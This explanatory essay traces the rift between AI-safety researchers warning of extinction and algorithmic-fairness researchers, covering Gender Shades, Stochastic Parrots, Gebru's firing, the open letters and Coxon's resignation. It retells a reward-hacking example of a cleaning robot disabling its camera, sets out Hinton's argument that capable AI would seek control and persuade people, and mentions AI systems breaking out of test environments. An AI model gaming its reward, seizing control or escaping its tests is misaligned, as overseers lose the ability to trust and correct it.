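# Expert warnings about AI risk and the objections of algorithmic fairness researchers

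## The two research communities and the break at Google

AI researchers disagree about which dangers of artificial intelligence deserve public attention and who should speak for the field. Some of the field's best-known scientists have warned, a few since 2015 and many more since 2023, that advanced AI could escape human control or even cause human extinction. Many researchers who study discrimination and accountability in systems already in use have replied that these warnings draw attention away from people AI is hurting now, serve the interests of the companies that build it, and come from a narrow group of people. The two groups were divided before ChatGPT made AI front-page news at the end of 2022. Much of the bad feeling goes back to events at Google in the winter of 2020–21.

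### Fairness research and the Gender Shades study

Algorithmic fairness researchers study how automated systems treat groups of people unequally, and how to measure, prevent and answer for that treatment. They also work on accountability and transparency, and outsiders often call them the AI ethics community.

Their most famous study, *Gender Shades* (2018), tested whether commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph work equally well for everyone. Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft's research division, built their own collection of test photographs because lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one existing collection and 86% of another. They used the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the skin types on a standard six-step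 scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted the first three steps as lighter and the last three as darker. In the spring of 2017 they tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

| Share of faces given the wrong gender | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
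| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program was almost 94% accurate on these portraits overall, but it got one darker-skinned woman in five wrong. This gap shows up only when the results are split by skin type and gender together. Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained it. The pattern held for South Africa's portraits, which were of good and even quality and included both lighter- and darker-skinned members. Microsoft's program misjudged 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that group and nobody else.

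The study covers software that guesses gender, which is a different task from identifying a person, and it does not show that the errors hurt anyone. Buolamwini and Gebru argued that errors could do harm because police forces use related software to look for suspects, and a confident mismatch there can lead to a false accusation. IBM and Microsoft still responded with contrite statements, according to Simonite's (2021) *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, the fullest account of Gebru's career up to that point.

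Fairness researchers use the term "present harms" for harms that AI already causes. A standard example is a wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match. The term also covers biased decisions about loans or bail, surveillance, and the exploitation of workers who label data.

The field's main conference grew partly out of a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning that began in 2014. Moritz Hardt, one of the workshop's founders, told Simonite that colleagues "thought it was silly to work on this", since the common view was that humans were biased and algorithms were not. By 2016 the workshop had sold out a hall at New York University's law school. A full conference followed in February 2018, and Buolamwini and Gebru presented their results there. The conference, now called FAccT (for Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), is where fairness researchers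 most want to publish.

Companies whose products the field examined began funding it early. Microsoft and Google were the workshop's only corporate sponsors in 2016, and by 2019 DeepMind (a sister company of Google), Spotify and Twitter had joined them in sponsoring the conference. Universities and foundations paid for some posts, but Simonite found that jobs outside the big companies were scarcer and paid much less. Researchers on company payrolls were at the center of the field, although Simonite points out that in mining or chemicals, independent experts distrust people who study pollution while employed by a company.

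### AI safety research

AI safety researchers work on keeping AI systems, especially very capable ones, reliable and under human control. Much of their work starts from the difficulty of telling a machine what one actually wants. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, several of them then at Google, uses the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it sees no mess. Such a robot can earn the reward by shutting off its camera.

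If a cleaning robot misbehaves, its operators can switch it off and try again. Safety researchers worry about systems capable enough to get around being switched off. They call the result loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot readily stop or correct them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Loss of control is the best-known way AI might lead to such an outcome, though some researchers worry as much about people who might use AI to make biological weapons. A lot of day-to-day safety work, such as making a model harder to trick into giving dangerous instructions, has little to do with extinction.

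Safety researchers publish at the general machine-learning conferences, in company reports and preprints, and on web forums such as the Alignment Forum. AI companies employ many of them, so safety research, like fairness research, has been funded partly by the companies its researchers worry about. Philanthropy has provided much of the rest of the money, above all Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since 2025), whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Governments now fund some of the work too, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute.

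The two communities disagreed about what was urgent. In 2016 Gebru counted six Black people among some 8,500 attendees at the field's largest conference. She wrote on Facebook afterwards that she was worried about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community", not about machines taking over the world.

### What *Stochastic Parrots* argued

Gebru joined Google in September 2018 to run its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, a specialist in software that describes images in words. By 2020 the industry was most excited about large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict which words are likely to appear. OpenAI had unveiled GPT-3 that June, and Google already used its own model, BERT, in its search engine. In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics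 of such models. Bender had not, so they decided to write a paper together, with five co-authors.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, uses earlier findings, with no new experiments, to make a case against routinely building ever bigger language models.

Bender and her co-authors object partly to the environmental harm of training large language models. They cite an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tons a year for an average person. That procedure was unusually wasteful because it also searched automatically for the best network design; training a basic version of BERT took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. They object just as much to how the harms and benefits are distributed. People in the Maldives may lose their islands to the sea, yet nobody was building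 large models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

The paper's longest argument is about training data. Collecting more text, it argues, does not make the collection more representative. The training text for GPT-2 came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and about two-thirds of American Reddit users were men. Cleaning the data can make the slant worse. The makers of one large collection removed every page containing any of some 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, and so probably lost much of what gay and transgender people write for each other. And once a collection is too large for anyone to describe, nobody can trace a harmful output back to its source. The paper proposes that researchers collect only as much text as they have the budget to document.

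The title comes from the paper's argument that readers supply any meaning they find in a language model's output. In training, a model is given only the form of language, not what the words refer to or what a speaker meant. Bender and her co-authors call such a model a stochastic parrot because it strings together bits of language by probability, "without any reference to meaning". The danger they describe is fluent text for which no person is accountable. They cite the case of a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" on Facebook in 2017. The site's translation software rendered it in Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him.

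The argument about meaning rests mostly on the nature of the training data. It has held up less well than the rest of the paper, because language models have since become far more capable than the word "parrot" suggests. The points about data, cost and accountability do not depend on it. None of the risks in the paper involves a system escaping its operators' control, but the paper was still a warning about large language models, drafted two years before ChatGPT and partly by employees of a company that was building them. Simonite writes that Mitchell expected people to find it boring, and an academic who saw the submitted version called it "middle of the road".

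### Two departures, two accounts

In late November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names from it. Gebru's manager then read her a list of objections from a document he had been told not to give her. On December 1 Gebru sent two emails. In one, she offered Kacholia to remove her own name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more open process for the future. Otherwise she would leave after making sure her team could cope. In the other, sent to an internal list for women in Google's main AI lab, she urged her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody at Google was held accountable for the results, and described the treatment of her paper as silencing. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces that email in full.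 The next day Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment immediately.

Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, gave the company's version to his staff. He wrote that Google requires two weeks to review a paper, but the authors had shared this one a day before its deadline. He said the paper overlooked recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. By his account, Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met her demands, and the company accepted her resignation.

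Both sides may be telling the truth about how much notice Google received. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before work on it began, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Dean knew of it in October. The formal submission could still have been late, but Dean conceded in his email that someone at Google approved the paper before it went out.

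Dean's complaint about the paper's quality is less credible. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found 128 references in the draft, and some discussion of the kinds of work he said it ignored. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for their coverage of the literature. FAccT's reviewers later accepted the paper. Missing citations are ordinarily fixed by revising a paper, so they would be a strange reason to withdraw it.

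Gebru and Google disagree about whether she resigned. She had said that she might leave, but on a condition and at a later date. Kacholia's reply also complained separately that parts of her email to colleagues were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", according to Gebru's tweets, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2020) in *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity*. Google would not have needed to complain about her conduct if it were only accepting a resignation. "Fired" seems the better word, though Google was still rejecting it in 2021.

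It remains unclear why Google wanted the paper withdrawn. One employee told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising, where Google makes its money. Others suspected a turf war with rival ethics teams inside the company. Gebru had also clashed with managers for two years over the treatment of women and Black employees, and some colleagues found her hard to work with. The popular account that Google fired her over a paper is therefore incomplete. In her Mastodon profile, Gebru attributes her firing to both her writing about language models and her efforts to draw attention to discrimination at work.

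Mitchell, convinced that racism and sexism had played a part in Gebru's removal, wrote a script to pull notes on allegedly discriminatory incidents from her company email, according to Simonite's sources inside Google. The company suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on February 19. In a statement that appears in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), it accused her of taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her for raising concerns about race and gender equity. Mitchell wrote that the company was punishing her team for the trauma of Gebru's firing, as Bloomberg News reported in *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021). Neither side gave the paper as the direct cause.

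Within two days of Gebru's departure, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a protest letter. Dean later apologized to staff for how he had handled her departure, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, and Google began to grade executives on diversity goals. FAccT's organizers dropped Google as a sponsor. They published the paper in March 2021 with four names on it, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and a note that an employer had made some of the seven authors remove their names. Bender (2021) listed all seven, including Mitchell, in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a talk that September.

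Gebru concluded that research of this kind needed an institution outside the industry. In December 2021, a year after she left Google, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which she still runs, with grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations among others. She told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, an interview for *Scientific American*, that science funding must come from somewhere other than corporations or the military. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports that later that year she won a Right Livelihood Award, sometimes called the "alternative Nobel", for her work on the harms and hype of AI.

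### Why the episode still rankled in 2023

In the spring of 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for his work on neural networks, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. In *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023), Mitchell said she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's removal. She called it "a privilege" that he could skip over the discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography already hurting people "to worry about something farther off".

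Gebru and Mitchell had criticized language models while working at Google, and both were out of their jobs within months. By Mitchell's account, Geoffrey Hinton, whose standing might have helped them, kept quiet. When he later raised an alarm about the same technology, he received worldwide press coverage, and many fairness researchers found the contrast galling.

Hinton explained the timing by saying he had only recently changed his mind about how well these systems can reason. That reasonably explains why he had not warned of extinction earlier, but not why he was silent about Gebru, since nobody needed a view on machine reasoning to object to how Google treated her. His silence in 2020 has no bearing on whether he was right in 2023. But his reason for resigning lends some support to the two women, because at 75 and with the field's highest honors, he too thought he had to leave Google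 before he could say what he believed.

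## The public warnings and how each was made

Hinton's resignation was one way of warning the public about AI. Other researchers have used open letters and one-sentence statements. The form of a warning affects who joins and how much they commit to. Six warnings matter most for the dispute with fairness researchers.

| Date | Warning | What it asked for | Who backed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Letter on robust and beneficial AI | More research | About 70 people at first, later over 11,000 |
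| March 2023 | Pause letter | A six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 1,100 people at first, 50,000 within two months |
| May 2023 | Hinton's departure from Google | A shared search for a solution | Hinton alone |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | "Global priority" for the risk, with no particular policy | Over 350 AI executives, researchers and engineers |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | A prohibition until two conditions hold | Over 15,000 people on the first day, later over 134,000 |
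| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic | Dissent by other researchers, and perhaps a temporary ban on improving models | Coxon, then several colleagues |

### The letter of January 2015

The earliest of the six warnings was an open letter that hardly reads like a warning. In the first days of 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. CSER, which studies existential risk at Cambridge, helped organize it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for it, according to CRASSH, a research center at Cambridge. Elon Musk and dozens of other future signers attended, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. The letter came out on January 11. It had more than 70 names, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*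 (2015).

The signers recommended research to make sure that AI systems "do what we want them to do", and wanted law, economics and philosophy to contribute. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), mentions "potential pitfalls" once and does not mention extinction. Few people in the field had any reason to refuse. Hinton signed, as did Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award with him. So did Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

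Four days later Musk announced $10 million in grants for this kind of research, so the signers quickly got part of what they had asked for. But their agreement was limited. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that AI could end humanity, signed the same text as LeCun, who became one of the best-known skeptics of that idea.

### The pause letter

Eight years later, in a letter dated March 22, 2023, the institute asked every lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. This would have cost companies money. The institute wanted every major developer to take part and outsiders to be able to verify the pause. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check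 that developers followed them.

Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* reproduces the institute's letter, which asks four questions about the dangers of machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and "loss of control of our civilization". The letter also makes longer-term demands, including new regulators, watermarks on synthetic content, legal liability for harm done by AI, and public money for safety research. This range allowed both people who worried only about fake news and people who expected the end of the world to sign in good conscience.

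More than 1,100 people had signed by the night of March 28. Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100* that the signers included Bengio, Musk, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Emad Mostaque, whose company, Stability AI, was itself an AI developer.

The letter's specific proposal also drew specific objections. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli, commenting at Daily Nous, worried that only conscientious developers would stop, which would leave the reckless ones ahead. Another commenter thought the list of demands would take six years rather than six months. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that few people at the leading AI labs, whose work the proposal would have interrupted, signed the letter.

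### Why experts signed the pause letter

News reports tended to treat the signers as a bloc. In *Why They're Worried*, a paper written for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some signers what they had meant. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public, and nearly all the early signers connected with MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, and they interviewed 21 people. The institute had personally invited hundreds of experts to sign in the weeks before publication, so these early signers gave the letter its credibility.

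Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause, and some thought it was the wrong thing to ask for. Only a few shared the concern about existential risk, and many worried far more about problems AI was already causing. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who had also signed in 2015, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

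They signed anyway to draw attention to the subject. Baeza-Yates saw that the famous names would give the letter public impact. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, hoped to reach regulators because, he said, "a thousand signatures won't make a difference". Others hoped to give nervous companies an excuse to slow down. All of them thought AI companies were moving too fast. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that signing meant weighing up a document and finding that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

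The interviewees' worries overlapped a good deal with those of fairness researchers. Most brought up lost jobs. Several feared that a few companies would collect the power and the profits. Winfield was angry about how Meta's contractors in Kenya treated the people who screened violent and disturbing posts, and others objected to the treatment of workers who label training data. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not want the whole world using an AI shaped by one privileged young white man. By contrast, James Koppel, a software engineer, argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build such systems.

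The sample is small, and three-quarters of the people Struckman and Kupiec wrote to did not contribute. The two students also steered the conversations toward "immediate and non-theoretical" concerns, which probably made existential risk look less important to the signers than it was. The study therefore cannot show what share of the 50,000 signers feared extinction, but it does suggest that signing the pause letter is poor evidence that someone believed any particular line of it. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute warned in a disclaimer in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its answers may not reflect the signers' views.

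The letter does not prove that thousands of experts expect a catastrophe, although some people cite it as proof. Critics who treat every signer as obsessed with machines of the distant future and indifferent to other people are also wrong about at least some of them.

### Hinton's reasons

Hinton gave his warning alone, so he did not have to compromise on a text. He explained himself at a technology conference two days after The New York Times broke the news that he had left Google, as Brown describes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Large language models had changed his mind about how computers compare with the brain. They have far fewer connections than a brain, yet by his estimate they hold a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. And when one copy of a model learns something, every other copy can get it immediately, whereas a person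 who has learned quantum mechanics needs a long time to teach it to someone else.

Hinton noted that AI systems have no built-in drives like hunger, but he expected that people would sooner or later let them set their own subgoals, the intermediate steps toward their assigned tasks. Because more control helps with almost any task, he argued, a capable system would soon adopt control as a subgoal. He thought that keeping such a system away from machinery would not be enough, because a system much smarter than people could talk them into acting for it. At worst, he said, humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

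Hinton's argument has an advantage over a signature alone because readers can challenge each step. A skeptic can ask why a system that pursues subgoals would pursue control so single-mindedly, or why its designers would fail to notice. Hinton reasoned about what such systems would do, and he reported no experiment in which one had done it.

He admitted that he had no simple solution and asked only that people "get together and think hard about it". He said that stopping development might be rational, but that it was naive to expect this while companies and countries were competing. The one hopeful sign he saw was that rivals have a reason to cooperate, because everyone faces the same threat.

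Hinton's resignation carried weight because of who he was. It was a modest sacrifice, since he gave his age as one of his reasons for leaving and did not accuse Google of wrongdoing. He has kept to his view. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction was a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026).

### The extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, four weeks after Hinton's announcement, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no estimate of how likely extinction is, no explanation of how it might happen, and no request to any company or government.

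Roose reported that this was deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about specific dangers and remedies. He said a long list of proposals "dilutes the message". The center first showed the sentence to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton. It then circulated at the big AI labs, where some employees signed it.

The statement gained signatures from people whom the pause letter had failed to win over. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, as did Hinton and Bengio. LeCun, then at Meta, did not sign. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced fears about AI only in private.

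Signing the statement did not require the three chief executives to change anything they did, and all three companies went on building more powerful systems. Someone who wanted those systems outlawed could also have signed it. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Emily Bender mocked the statement on the day it appeared, describing it as a way to distract people from what the companies were doing.

A signature on the extinction statement is better evidence of what the signer believes than one on the pause letter. People could sign the pause letter for many different reasons, but the statement makes a single claim, and anyone who thought extinction from AI was science fiction would have found it hard to sign. After May 2023, nobody could plausibly say that only outsiders and eccentrics took the idea seriously. The statement didn't show how likely the signers thought extinction was or what they would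 give up to prevent it.

### The superintelligence statement

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, by which it meant AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in".

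The signatories were far more varied than in 2023. The current online version of the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell alongside the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. The institute had counted more than 15,000 signatures by that evening, and the total later passed 134,000. The announcement lists none of the three chief executives who had signed the extinction statement.

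A short statement can call for a policy and still draw many signatures, but it seems to lose the support of the people who would have to follow that policy. The signature totals are a weak guide to expert opinion, because the institute invited the general public to sign, while the 350 people who signed in May 2023 work on AI.

The one-sentence statement can be read in different ways. Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who also signed, called superintelligence "completely unnecessary". Russell's reading would let developers go ahead once they had met the conditions, while Harari seems to see no reason to go ahead at all. The statement also does not specify who would decide that scientists agree, how public support would be measured, or who would enforce the ban in the meantime.

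The institute published a poll of Americans alongside it, in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because people who don't support the status quo may be undecided or may just want some rules.

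### Coxon's resignation

By the summer of 2026, AI company employees were organizing their own warnings. In July, more than 1,100 of them, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought so many had signed because they could support preparing to act without agreeing that the time had come.

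On September 8, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). By self-improving he meant AI that helps to design its own successors. He added that the people building these systems earnestly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many of them toned this down when they spoke to the press.

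Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of competition, though he did not call it a sham. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a rival would otherwise get there first. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". His charge of irresponsibility was therefore mostly about the race and what he expected it to lead to.

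Coxon mainly appealed to fellow researchers, whom he urged to "take this moment to call for different conditions". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes a later post in which he wrote that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In another post, he objected to a private company making such a decision alone.

Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares, while the company was preparing to go public. He pointed out to Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He did keep his shares in OpenAI, so he still stood to profit from the industry he was criticizing. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it doesn't show that he was right about the danger.

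Better evidence for part of his account came within about 90 minutes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Hubinger still worked for the company and had no obvious reason to make up claims that would embarrass it.

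Hubinger confirmed that people inside the company hold this fear. His figure is a personal estimate, not based on any measurement or model, and it covers the ten years to 2036, while Coxon wrote of the end of the decade. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded. He had no number for literal extinction but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to come through at the current pace, Zeteo reported. On September 13, Amodei said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. The day before, he had published an essay in which pacing AI development did not include halting model training.

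Coxon's first post had 169 million views by then. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares this reach with that of two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon was no more senior than they were, and his message was much the same.

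Preparation explains some of the difference. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, according to paddo, who takes this as a sign of an ordinary press embargo. The timing also helped, because that summer AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments and Americans had turned against building data centers. But paddo gives most of the credit to the colleagues who agreed with him, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes Hubinger's reply as the moment the story exploded. The view counts fit this explanation, since by September 10 Hubinger's reply had 40 million views and the post he was answering had 24 million.

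None of this makes the warning more likely to be true. Lichtenberg borrows Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible just because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

Journalists complained that Coxon had offered no documents or examples of misconduct. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted him to name projects that regulators could stop, or managers who had ignored a danger. She argued that without such details he was more likely to spread anxiety than to change anything. She is right that a regulator could do little with his posts, but her complaint that he had no answer overlooks the temporary ban. Forlini also suspected that his vagueness might make it easier for others to speak up. That seems plausible, since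 an employee risks much less by publicly admitting a general fear than by confirming an accusation against a particular boss.

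## What fairness researchers replied and what they asked for

Forlini complained that Coxon gave regulators little to act on, and fairness researchers had been making a similar complaint since 2023. They wanted more discussion of what to do and less of what to fear. In most of their replies to the warnings, they diagnosed what was wrong with both AI and the warnings, and made demands of companies and lawmakers. People who reject the diagnosis could still accept most of the demands.

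### Replies to the pause letter and the extinction statement

In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) answered the pause letter three days after it appeared. They backed its call for watermarks and other ways to tell real media from synthetic, which they said they had proposed in 2021. They also agreed that society should not leave decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders". But they did not want academics to make those decisions either, since those enjoying the AI boom largely depended on Silicon Valley for money.

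Even so, they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good proposals. They traced the letter's interest in "powerful digital minds" to longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is among the most important things people can do. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI does today, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of other people's data on a massive scale, a flood of synthetic media and the growing power of a few companies.

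They also objected to describing AI systems as if they had minds. They argued that people who imagine somebody behind the text trust it too readily and blame the machine instead of the company when something goes wrong. Gebru had already told The Markup that such language lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems".

The researchers therefore wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model design, label synthetic media, take responsibility for their products' output, and stop exploiting workers. They also wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as immigrants facing automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatized by filtering model output.

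The fairness researchers argued that companies had chosen to race to build ever larger systems for profit, and they rejected the idea that "our only choice is how fast to run". They did not ask for a six-month pause, which would have slowed development without changing its direction.

Gebru and colleagues went too far when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. It raises concerns about machine-made propaganda and lost jobs, and calls for legal liability. They were right that it leaves out the people who label data and filter output. Some signers, such as Alan Winfield, cared about those workers too, but the letter did not show this.

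Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) were more conciliatory in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on May 30, the day the extinction statement appeared. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, Jeremy Howard helped found the teaching group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton. They granted that recent advances had perhaps made it more likely that a future system would wipe out humanity. But they argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and they doubted that this danger was as pressing as the pandemic, the threat of nuclear war over Ukraine, or climate change.

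Lazar and colleagues put a dilemma to the signers. If the signers believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should stop trying to make such systems safe and call for their elimination. If they believed that the danger depended on some unforeseeable scientific advance, as Lazar and colleagues thought most of them did, the harms already under way should come first.

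This dilemma is a serious problem for the three chief executives who signed and kept building. But it leaves out people, such as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who see a modest chance of disaster fairly soon and want to spend the time preparing. Lazar and colleagues also offered no evidence that the danger was far off, apart from their impression of what the signers thought.

They also expected that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. They wrote that the greatest risks of technology have historically come from people who used it to gather power and wealth, and that the executives who signed were in the best position to do that.

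Lazar and colleagues asked for institutions that would reduce today's risks and be ready for new ones. They also endorsed the precautionary principle, which means acting against a serious possible harm before there is proof that it will happen. They wanted to ask whether there was "a democratic majority for creating such systems at all", and to give more power to groups missing from the list of signers. They wrote that extreme risks "should be part of that conversation, but they should not dominate it".

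### The FAccT statement of June 2023

Two weeks later the fairness researchers' conference, FAccT, met in Chicago. Its five-member executive committee, which included Lazar, signed a statement along with members of the wider community. VentureBeat reported more than 150 signers during the conference, and the number later passed 250.

The signers at FAccT began their five-sentence statement by welcoming "the growing calls" to develop AI in a way that protects the public interest and fundamental rights. They wrote that their research had long anticipated the harms of AI, from faulty algorithms that deny people lifesaving health care to language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation. They said it also showed how to "design, audit, or resist AI systems". Their one demand was that policymakers "fully deploy" existing tools. They did not specify which tools, propose any law, or mention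 extinction or a pause.

The wording is friendlier than in the *Stochastic Parrots* statement, and it covers systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", which can include very advanced ones. Both probably help explain who signed. Gebru, Buolamwini and Narayanan signed, as did Deborah Raji of Berkeley, who is known for her work on auditing AI. So did several people on the other side of the dispute, including the safety researchers David Krueger and Andrew Critch, and Haydn Belfield of CSER at Cambridge. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who had signed the pause letter despite disagreeing with it, signed this one too.

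The FAccT statement therefore has the same weakness as the extinction statement. People who disagree about a great deal could sign it because it contained no specific requests. The signatures show that some safety researchers were willing to publicly support work on present harms, but not how they would rank that work against preventing extinction.

### Hanna and Bender's case against the risk itself

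Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, the director of research at Gebru's institute, DAIR, were much less conciliatory. Their Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, appeared in print in February 2024 as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". They called AI's potential to wipe out humanity "imagined" and contrasted it with wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. They also pointed to discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that employers use to underpay workers.

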